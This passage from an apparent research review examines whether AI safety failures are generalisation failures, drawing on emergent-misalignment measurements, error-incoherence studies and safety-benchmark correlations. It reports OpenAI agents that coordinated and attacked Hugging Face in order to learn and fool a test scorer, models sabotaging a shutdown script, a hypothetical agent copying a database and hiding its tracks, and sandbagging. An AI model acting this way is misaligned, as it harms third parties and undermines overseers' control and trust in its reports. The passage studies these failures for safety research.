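For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. These control models barely changed, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning on those subjects can explain the misalignment. The remaining dataset, insecure code, has a secure-code control that shares fewer than 5% of its prompts.

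If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, EMERGE reports the shift

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the possible increase that actually happened. If a model deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, Δ is 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5. The same 20-point increase from a starting rate of zero would give only 0.2. This matters for deception, because the original models' rates were already between 46% and 70%.

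The results below are averages over the 13 datasets. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

| Model | Overall shift | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy | Capability | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.223 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
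| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.116 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.173 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Susceptibility had no clear relationship with model size. Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed, but this may be because the training method modified only part of its unusual architecture. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between runs.

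Models with similar overall shifts sometimes differed widely in which behaviours changed. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B had overall shifts of 0.236 and 0.217, but Qwen became much more sycophantic and Gemma hardly did. Gemma 4 31B looks fairly resistant overall, but its shift in deception was 0.425.

The older eight-question rate also misses such differences. It correlates well with the overall size of the change (0.84 across the 104 fine-tuned models), but among 1,317 pairs of these models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. The insecure-code dataset and one of the mathematics datasets both had average rates of 0.00, although the first shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the second shifted deception by 0.31.

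Many of the identical pairs probably share a rate of zero, so part of the problem may be that eight questions are too few to detect a moderate change. But adding more questions of the same kind helps only a little. The rate from eight questions leaves 40.5% of the variation in the profiles unexplained, and the rate from 56 questions leaves 35.8%.

### How far capability loss explains the shifts

EMERGE measures capability with school science questions, mathematics problems and instruction-following tests. If the average score falls by more than five percentage points while misalignment rises, it flags the result as possibly confounded. Averaged across the datasets, only Ministral 3 14B and Gemma 3 4B lost more than five points.

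Ministral also had the largest overall shift, so lost capability may account for part of its score. But its shift in dangerous content was as large as its shift in deception, and lost knowledge explains factual errors more naturally than it explains dangerous content. Gemma 3 4B lost 5.9 points of capability and Gemma 3 12B gained 1.3, yet their overall shifts were almost the same. Qwen3 8B also became more misaligned while its capability score rose slightly, so capability loss cannot be the general explanation.

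The capability score misses some of the damage, though. Qwen3 8B's share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 points while its capability score rose. EMERGE excludes incoherent replies from the behaviour scores, so this model's behaviour shift is measured on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers. This is a milder form of the problem with agents that seem safe because they are incapable.

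### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

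The most detailed account of their reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Many of the agents had been given tasks they could not complete by the permitted route. They had worked out the flags but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it.

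METR had other AI agents read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and classify their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons. They included getting access to the scorer or information about it for 97 agents, getting solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89, and helping the other agents for 21. The scorer was the main reason for about 60%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

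In the transcripts METR sampled, agents often acknowledged that their actions were outside the task, and some questioned whether the actions were ethical. A few withdrew, but such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI was just completing a task and didn't know it was hacking, but METR's evidence contradicts the second claim.

The attack was a safety failure because the agents took actions that nobody had authorised. In the classification by Shah and colleagues, it is closer to misalignment than to a mistake, since many agents knew they were exceeding their task. It also took skill, which makes it a poor example of a capability failure. However, a factual error prolonged the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the flags they already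 had.

Whether the behaviour was also a generalisation failure depends on which part of it one considers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised communication to generalisation from training that allowed agents to work together. If this is correct, the agents carried cooperation over to situations where OpenAI did not want it, which resembles the CoinRun failure.

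OpenAI found that complex forms of the cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. The company says this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the test. This differs from CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the training levels left the goal ambiguous. Here, part of the reward apparently went to the wrong behaviour, and the model may have applied in the test exactly what it had learned.

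In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. Safe behaviour under those conditions therefore did not guarantee safe behaviour in the internal test.

These causes are provisional because they rest on OpenAI's own account, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and analyse the training data.

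The incident also shows the same weakness in accuracy scores that CoinRun does. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from this group. An agent that reports that a task is impossible and stops gets no credit, and the same is true of an agent that attacks another company without submitting a flag.

### Whether to call these generalisation failures

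All these cases could be called generalisation failures, because the model generalised in a way its developers did not intend. The definition used here already covers CoinRun, where collecting the coin did not carry over to levels with the coin elsewhere. Emergent misalignment fits less easily, because the model had answered ordinary questions safely before narrow fine-tuning changed its answers, and the questions had not become unfamiliar. The definition would have to count any unintended spread of behaviour as a generalisation failure to include this case.

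The wider definition is useful because it prompts developers to consider what the training data leave unspecified. Moving the coin around within a small area solved the CoinRun problem, and giving an educational reason for the insecure code prevented broad misalignment. Neither remedy made the model more skilful. A developer who thinks of generalisation only as keeping accuracy high on new inputs might not look for such remedies.

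But the wider definition loses most of the predictions that made the original idea worth testing. If unsafe behaviour comes from poor generalisation in the ordinary sense, it should occur mostly on inputs unlike the training data, and models that become more harmful should usually become less accurate too. Yet emergent misalignment appears on plain questions, and some of the models in EMERGE became more harmful without losing capability. These results count against the narrow claim. The wider claim is consistent with them, but it would also be consistent with the opposite results, such as harm confined to questions about code.

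Developers intend their models to be safe, so under the wider definition almost every safety failure on a new input is also a generalisation failure. The claim that the two are the same is then nearly true by definition. The main exceptions are harmful behaviours that training rewarded, such as the cheating OpenAI found, because these already occur on the training tasks.

The definition regains some predictive content if it comes with an explanation of how behaviour will spread. The persona explanation predicts that fine-tuning will strengthen patterns that researchers can locate beforehand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues went further by using internal responses from before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores after it. EMERGE offers a harder test, because deception showed the largest of the eight shifts in nine of the 13 datasets. An explanation that predicted both this pattern and the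 four exceptions in advance would be much more informative than the label "generalisation failure".

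## Random errors and consistent errors

After the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent consistently kept running to the end of the level. Other failures occur on some attempts but not others, even when the prompt stays the same. Rewording the prompt cannot by itself distinguish these two kinds of failure because each new wording is also a new attempt, as in Heverin's study.

Running the same prompt several times can separate random errors from consistent ones. A failure in every run suggests that the model has learned a wrong rule or lacks some knowledge. A model that fails in one run out of ten can usually do the task but is unreliable.

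### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to study whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They used a standard division from statistics, in which each outcome is a number that can be compared with the right value:

error = bias² + variance.

Error is the average squared distance between the outcomes and the right value. Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the right value, and variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

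error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

In these three examples, the right value is 0.

| Outcomes of four runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| −3, 3, −3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

In the last row, three outcomes are 1 below the average and one is 3 above it, so the variance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4, or 3. This row has the smallest error of the three but high incoherence, because the ratio describes the make-up of the error, not its size.

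The exact calculation depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, the commercial models gave a probability for each option. Let *y* be the ideal answer, with all the probability on the correct option, *f* the model's probabilities in one run, and *f̄* their average over runs (a geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1). The main results use

bias term = KL(y ‖ f̄) and variance term = average of KL(f̄ ‖ f),

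where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The bias term replaces bias² in the ratio.

In the coding benchmark SWE-bench, an agent fixes a bug in a program, and unit tests check the fix. If the fix passes a given test in a fraction *ȳ* of runs, bias² for that test is (1 − ȳ)² and the variance is ȳ(1 − ȳ). The researchers averaged both over the tests. For multiple-choice questions on topics such as the model being switched off, they compared the model's choices with the answer labelled as aligned. They also asked the questions without options and measured how much the replies varied in meaning, because bias is hard to define for open-ended replies.

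The squared-error formula becomes simpler when an outcome is either right or wrong. If a model fails in a share *p* of runs, the error is p, bias² is p², the variance is p(1 − p) and the incoherence is 1 − p. On a single pass-or-fail item, incoherence gives no information beyond the failure rate, and it rises whenever the model improves without becoming perfect. Over many items, incoherence can distinguish models that have the same failure rate. If one model fails each item in one run out of ten and another always fails the same tenth of the items, both fail 10% of the time, but the first has an incoherence of 0.9 and the second has an incoherence of 0.

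### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, running each item at least 30 times. Across all tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions usually take longer, so this pattern might only reflect difficulty. The researchers therefore split each question's runs at the median reasoning length. On GPQA, accuracy differed little between the two groups, but the longer runs were much more incoherent. The result was similar for the number of actions in SWE-bench. These comparisons keep the question the same, but they don't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model that loses track of the problem may reason for longer as a result. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which set how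 much a model should reason, incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs usually consisted of three runs with each of ten sets of example questions. The measured variance therefore includes the effect of changing the text before the question, as well as the variation between runs of an identical prompt. For the safety questions, every run repeated the same prompt exactly.

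Model size had no consistent effect on how incoherent errors were. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on the easier MMLU questions but more incoherent on the hardest group. Gemma 3 followed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, while Llama 3 did not.

In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so their remaining errors were more incoherent.

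Averaging several answers reduces random error. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging over *E* runs divided the variance by about *E* and left the bias unchanged. Averaging cannot help once an agent has deleted a file or sent an email.

### Accidents or wrong goals

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that a common fear about superintelligent AI assumes "supercoherent" behaviour, meaning that the AI consistently pursues one goal. He pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, often undermine their own aims.

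Hägele and colleagues argue from their results that failures in more capable systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. More capable systems will take on harder tasks, which need longer reasoning and more actions. Long runs tend to fail inconsistently, and larger models don't reliably avoid this. If they are right, researchers should worry relatively more about developers training for badly chosen goals, and about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the developers wanted.

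The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this prediction depends on an unusual meaning of "incoherence". By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent, though it might be extremely capable and rarely make mistakes, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. In the discussion under the post, members of the research team agreed that the term had confused readers, and they later revised their own summary. But they defended the inference, arguing that a highly capable model with very little bias would be less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal in every run, and that a deceptive model that did so would show up as biased. The critic replied that a deceptive model could behave well while researchers were measuring it. The team's defence does not address this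 possibility, because bias measured in a test is weak evidence about a model that behaves differently outside it.

The post also distinguishes inability from a tendency to pursue a different goal. The smallest networks in the function experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the correct path, and nothing suggests that they had a different goal. Inability can also look like good behaviour, as it did in the phone agents that avoided harm by tapping empty parts of the screen. The faster fall in bias is therefore weak evidence that advanced systems will learn the right goal before they become good at pursuing goals.

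One commenter objected that unpredictable behaviour should not count as incoherence, because it is sometimes the best strategy, as in many games. This objection applies to tests that score individual moves, but not to tests that score only the final result, where a player who wins every time has no error, however varied the moves. Another commenter defended the research, arguing that a competent system with a wrong goal, such as the CoinRun agent, would have little reason to vary its behaviour. Inconsistent failures would then be evidence against such a goal, though this commenter considered the present evidence extremely weak.

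Inconsistent failures may also have several causes. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* proposes that an agent may lose track of information from earlier in a task, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. To separate them, an experimenter could repeat the relevant information just before the decision, then give the agent an explicit chance to ask for more, and see which failures remain. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the incoherence in long runs, but nobody had tested this on the original data. The prediction fits the results in *SEAM*, where computer-use agents were less likely to judge that they should stop if they had read the decisive fact several screens earlier.

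*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) accepts the finding about variance but rejects the conclusion that organisations should focus on accidents. Kinne is concerned about a model whose answers gradually move away from reality while staying consistent with one another. Comparing its answers with correct, current ones would reveal a large bias, but organisations often lack such answers for open-ended work. Kinne has a commercial interest in the problem because she founded a company with a method for detecting this drift, but consistent answers are not enough to show that a model is right.

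### When different answers are not contradictions

A model may also give different answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. Most of this resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over the task.

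To reduce these problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that had either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a share *p_k* of the replies falls into position *k*, the spread is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

and e^H gives the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions, for example, gives 2.

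Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 effective positions. Models fine-tuned on narrow data, including insecure code, did much worse. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, often named Hitler when asked who it was, but it was equally likely to do so when the user asked "Who am I?"

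These results complicate the persona explanation of emergent misalignment. A rate of harmful answers does not distinguish a model with one stable malicious character from a model that switches between several. But lost ability may partly explain the difference, because the two most inconsistent models also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a school mathematics test.

Graham and colleagues also asked the models 20 factual questions in three framings, such as with a promised reward or a threat of punishment. The fine-tuned models again did poorly and the commercial ones did well. The models that were inconsistent between runs were therefore also inconsistent between prompts, although the experiment did not test whether framing affected refusals.

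They also dispute the findings on error incoherence, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on Hägele and colleagues' data. Both results can be true. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the model becomes more consistent even though variance rises from 40% to 67% of the error. Graham and colleagues' measure, like the flip rate, misses dangerous advice that never changes.

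### Rare harm with a purpose

The outcomes 0, 0, 0 and 4 could come from an agent that finishes its work properly three times and, in the fourth run, decides to copy a customer database to an outside server, plans the steps and hides its tracks. The agent's error incoherence across the four runs is 0.75, the same as if the fourth run had failed because of a mistyped folder name. Every action in the harmful run served one purpose, but the calculation uses only the outcomes of the four runs. In their reply to critics, members of the research team acknowledged that they had not studied whether errors within a single run were consistent with one another.

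The attack on Hugging Face, which about 58% of the agents joined, shows that purposeful harm can vary between agents. If these had been repeated runs of one task, scoring only whether each agent joined would give an incoherence of about 0.42, even though many agents had reached the decision to attack through reasoning. This figure is only an illustration, because the agents could communicate and worked on different tasks.

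To tell a purposeful act from an accident, researchers need to check whether the agent's actions in the harmful runs served the same end. They can also look for a trigger. Suppose the agent copies the database only after an error message suggests that nobody is recording its actions. If the message appears in a quarter of runs, the harm looks random. If researchers repeated the task with the message always present, the failure would become consistent.

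### Asking for the same harmful thing many times

Testing only one reply to each harmful request can also miss rare unsafe replies. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 requests from each of four safety benchmarks. As they collected more replies to each request, the share of requests with at least one unsafe reply rose steadily on all four benchmarks. It also rose with settings that made replies more varied. They conclude that safety training usually makes unsafe answers less likely without removing the model's capacity to produce them.

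The arithmetic is the same as for worst-of-k failure across rewordings. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of 64 replies is unsafe is 47%.

A model that refuses 99% of requests when each is sampled once could still grant nearly half of them at least once in 64 replies, if its errors are random. If its errors are consistent, it would grant only the same 1% of requests each time. Distinguishing these cases requires sampling each request repeatedly.

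Larsen estimated how many replies are needed to establish how a model usually responds. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed with the verdict from many replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. He recommends one reply per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is too few replies for finding rare harm. In his more detailed analysis of this model, 17.7% of requests got the same label in at least 16 of 20 runs, but not in all 20. A test that reports only the usual label would leave out these exceptions.

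A model with stable labels is not necessarily safe either. Of the four models Larsen tested, Gemma 3 12B had the most stable labels but the smallest share of replies that were refusals, 78.5%. Qwen3 8B's labels were less stable, but 92.5% of its replies were refusals.

If a model refuses the same request in all 20 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

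More replies also give an automatic judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of safe replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, testing 64 replies per request would produce at least one false alarm for 47% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels for the models that both assessed, so people need to check the replies behind any reported rare failure.

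## Whether robustness and safety scores rise and fall together

To see whether scores for safety and for robustness on ordinary tasks rise and fall together, researchers can compare many models, or retrain one model and measure what else changes. Comparing models is easier, but retraining gives better evidence about causes.

### Robustness tests that mostly measure ability

An early comparison comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. To find out which safety tests allow this, they first needed a single measure of ability, so they ran 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put the results in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis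 then gives the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the score of model *i* is

capability score = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. Ren, Basart and colleagues then compared how the models ranked by capability score and on each safety test, where higher scores mean safer behaviour. They give rank correlations as percentages, so 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse order.

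| Test | Content | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Ordinary language tasks, unaltered | 61.7% |
| AdvGLUE | The same kinds of task with typos, replaced words and paraphrases | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same kinds of task with stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| ANLI | Inference questions selected because they fooled older models | 81.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in templates written by people | −31.4% |
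| TAP | Harmful requests reworded by a language model | −42.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests followed by an optimised string of characters | −28.4% |

The 12 ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ANLI and AdvGLUE behave much like two more tests of ability, while resistance to disguised harmful requests does not. The result for unaltered GLUE tasks makes it harder to conclude from this that robustness and safety are separate. Those tasks already had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, and the alterations in AdvGLUE hardly changed that. AdvGLUE counts correct answers to altered questions, so a model that is better at the tasks gets a higher score even if the alterations reduce its accuracy as much as they reduce other models'.

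Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 72% when the questions change, and another's falls from 60% to 54%. AdvGLUE would rank the first model higher. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the ratio of the new accuracy to the original, which would rank the second model higher, at 0.9 against 0.8. The high correlations therefore provide little evidence about whether robustness in this narrower sense depends on ability.

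The same problem affects tests of calibration, which measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5% across the chat models. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

The comparison also changes the subject and the type of attack together. The ordinary tasks contain typos, paraphrases and hard examples, while the harmful requests come with jailbreaks. Results for image classifiers suggest that the type of attack matters. Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on images with small, deliberately optimised distortions had a correlation of −41.8%. The second test involved no harmful content, yet its result resembles the one for jailbreaks. Testing both subjects with both types of attack would separate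 the two explanations.

These figures relate each test to ability, not to the other tests, but they do limit how strongly two tests can be correlated. If *a* and *b* are two tests' correlations with ability across the same models, their correlation with each other must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For ANLI and the human jailbreaks, the range is −0.81 to 0.29, which rules out a strong positive link among these 26 models but not a weak one. Because the sample is small, the usual 95% interval for the −31.4% correlation runs from about −63% to 10%, so jailbreak resistance may have had no relationship with ability. The weakest models may also have resisted the more elaborate jailbreaks because they didn't understand them, which could explain some of the negative correlation.

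Other safety tests varied just as widely in their correlation with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise moral considerations, and −66.8% for resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer. Ren, Basart and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge follow capability more closely than scores on tests of how a model tends to behave, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

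### Newer data from 121 models

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Deniz and colleagues provide newer results from aiXamine, which combines 46 tests into nine scores. They tested 121 models, including small versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Two of the scores measure robustness on ordinary tasks. The adversarial robustness score is accuracy on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. The out-of-distribution robustness score is accuracy at judging the sentiment of texts that have typos or imitate the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or tweets, for example.

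The safety scores include safety alignment, which covers harmful and toxic prompts, and jailbreak robustness, which covers three collections of disguised ones. The over-refusal score is higher when a model refuses fewer harmless requests.

The two robustness scores had a correlation of 0.75 with each other. The over-refusal score had a correlation of −0.39 with jailbreak robustness and −0.22 with safety alignment, so models that resisted harmful requests better also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Deniz and colleagues call this cost a "safety tax". Their discussion doesn't give the correlations between robustness on ordinary tasks and safety, but they list the scores of 42 models, from which anyone can calculate them:

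| Pair of scores | All 42 models | Without two distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution and adversarial robustness | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness and jailbreak robustness | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness and safety alignment | 0.56 | −0.05 |
| Adversarial robustness and jailbreak robustness | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial robustness and safety alignment | 0.47 | −0.05 |

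Two models with extremely low scores create most of the apparent link. Without them, out-of-distribution robustness barely correlates with either safety score. Adversarial robustness still correlates modestly with jailbreak robustness, but AdvGLUE accuracy partly measures ability, so this could mean only that the stronger models in this list also resist jailbreaks somewhat better. Neither robustness score correlates above 0.26 with the over-refusal score.

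Both low-scoring models came from distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.9 for adversarial robustness, and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. Out-of-distribution robustness fell from 79.4 to 10.0, safety alignment from 96.6 to 73.4, and jailbreak robustness from 55.4 to 43.9. Deniz and colleagues attribute the low scores to training the smaller model only on its teacher's text, without ever correcting the text it writes itself. They argue that this makes the model overconfident, so that small changes in the input can reverse its answer.

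That explanation doesn't fit the size of the fall. The AdvGLUE tasks ask for one of a few labels, so a model that guessed would get about a third or more right. A score of 2.6 suggests that the distilled model rarely gave an answer the scorer could accept. Deniz and colleagues limited most answers to 2,048 tokens (fragments of text), and a model trained to reason at length may have reached that limit before answering. The drop in safety alignment is harder to explain this way, since an unfinished answer usually gives less harmful help. Distillation may therefore have damaged safety, but this case is weak evidence that robustness and safety failed for the same reason.

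aiXamine also measures how much a model's score varies between the categories of a single test. On average, a model's best and worst categories were 13.6 points apart for out-of-distribution robustness and 47.0 points apart for jailbreak robustness. Deniz and colleagues compare current safety training to overfitting, because models learn to refuse familiar kinds of request and fail on others. But the gap for safety alignment was only 16.8 points, and the gap for adversarial robustness, which involves no harmful requests, was 35.8. The type of attack again seems to matter at least as much as the subject. Scores close to 100 also leave little room for a gap, and most models scored higher on safety alignment and out-of-distribution robustness than on jailbreak robustness.

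### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

A single correlation between robustness and safety also assumes that safety is one trait. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption with eight benchmarks and 192 models. They used a simpler version of the method that Zhang, Patel and colleagues applied to languages. For model *m* and test item *j*, the two-parameter model is

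P(desired response) = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)).

Here θ is the model's ability on the benchmark, which for a test of harmful requests means its tendency to refuse. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has an even chance of giving the desired response, and the discrimination *a* measures how quickly that chance changes with ability near that point. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time when *a* is 2 but only 62% when *a* is 0.5. An item with high discrimination therefore gives the researchers more information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

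Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability, θ, separately for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three because a single safety factor fitted the data poorly. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found a strong common factor in refusals of different types of harm, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks also cover over-refusal and truthfulness.

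| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both contain harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An average over the eight benchmarks would therefore reward some models for refusing more of everything.

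In *Safetywashing*, TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 81.2% with capability, so this study's truthfulness factor might also follow ability. If it does, strict refusal is nearly independent of ability in this larger and newer set of models, because its correlation with truthfulness is near zero. But none of the eight benchmarks measures whether rewording ordinary questions changes the answers, so the study can't directly test the link between robustness and safety.

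Of the safety benchmarks, AHB comes closest to a robustness test, because it tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when the style changes. It belongs to the same factor as HarmBench, which suggests that models that refuse more plain harmful requests also refuse more restyled ones. That could be because their safety training generalises well, or because they refuse more requests of every kind.

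The factors may also partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. Every benchmark in the first factor uses language models as judges, while both benchmarks in the third check replies for set phrases (see the table). This could explain why Do-Not-Answer, a collection of harmful requests, groups with TruthfulQA and not with HarmBench. Desai and colleagues saw signs of a similar effect from shared formats. Scoring all the replies with one judge would show whether the three factors remain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear from their data whether there are two factors or three.

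Their method is useful in practice even if the factors change. By choosing each item based on a model's earlier responses, they could estimate its score on several benchmarks from about ten items, which reduced the cost by 97–99%. This advantage mostly disappeared for individual benchmarks once the test had 50 items.

They also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately distorts its test results. They used a prompt to tell the model that it was being tested and should be as cautious as possible. A model that suddenly refuses only some types of request produces an unlikely pattern of passes and failures. By checking for such patterns and comparing the model's results with its earlier ability, they detected 94–97% of the altered runs. They didn't try this on models trained to avoid detection.

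### Models that are too closely related

Each model counts as a separate data point in all these correlations, but many of the models are versions of one another. The 192 models include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen group. Models in a family often share pretraining data and safety training, and sometimes a base model, so 36 Qwen models provide much less information than 36 models from separate developers. Models from different developers may also be related, if one was trained on another's output.

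On aiXamine, five Qwen3.5 models scored between 98.6 and 99.5 for jailbreak robustness but only about 85 to 87 for safety alignment. Excluding the two distilled models, the correlation between these scores across the remaining 40 listed models is −0.41. Without the five Qwen models, it is 0.21. So in this list, whether models that resist disguised requests also tend to resist plain ones depends on one developer's choices.

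Even a correlation between robustness and safety scores across models from unrelated developers could simply reflect the developers' budgets, since a rich company can buy both more varied training data and more safety testing. Differences in model size have a similar effect, because very small models do badly on many kinds of test.

A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a common cause either. A model that understands more styles of writing might recognise disguised harm more often but also be better at carrying out disguised requests, and these effects could cancel out. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by retraining a model and comparing it with its earlier version.

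### Training for consistent responses

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to two prompts that should get the same response. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, applied it to ordinary questions and to harmful requests. Their method uses two copies of a model. The teacher, which stays fixed, sees a clean prompt *x*, such as a plain harmful request that it already refuses. The student sees the same request in a jailbreak, *x′*, and writes a reply. For each token *yₜ* in that reply, the method compares

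δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | x′) − log P_teacher(yₜ | x),

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier part of the reply. Suppose the student starts to comply and gives the next token a probability of 0.5, while the teacher, which saw the plain request, gives it 0.01. Then δ is log 50, or about 3.9, and training makes the student less likely to continue that way. The older, offline method instead has the teacher write its replies in advance and trains the student to copy them. Han and colleagues argue that this teaches the student the surface of particular replies, whereas their method corrects what the student actually writes.

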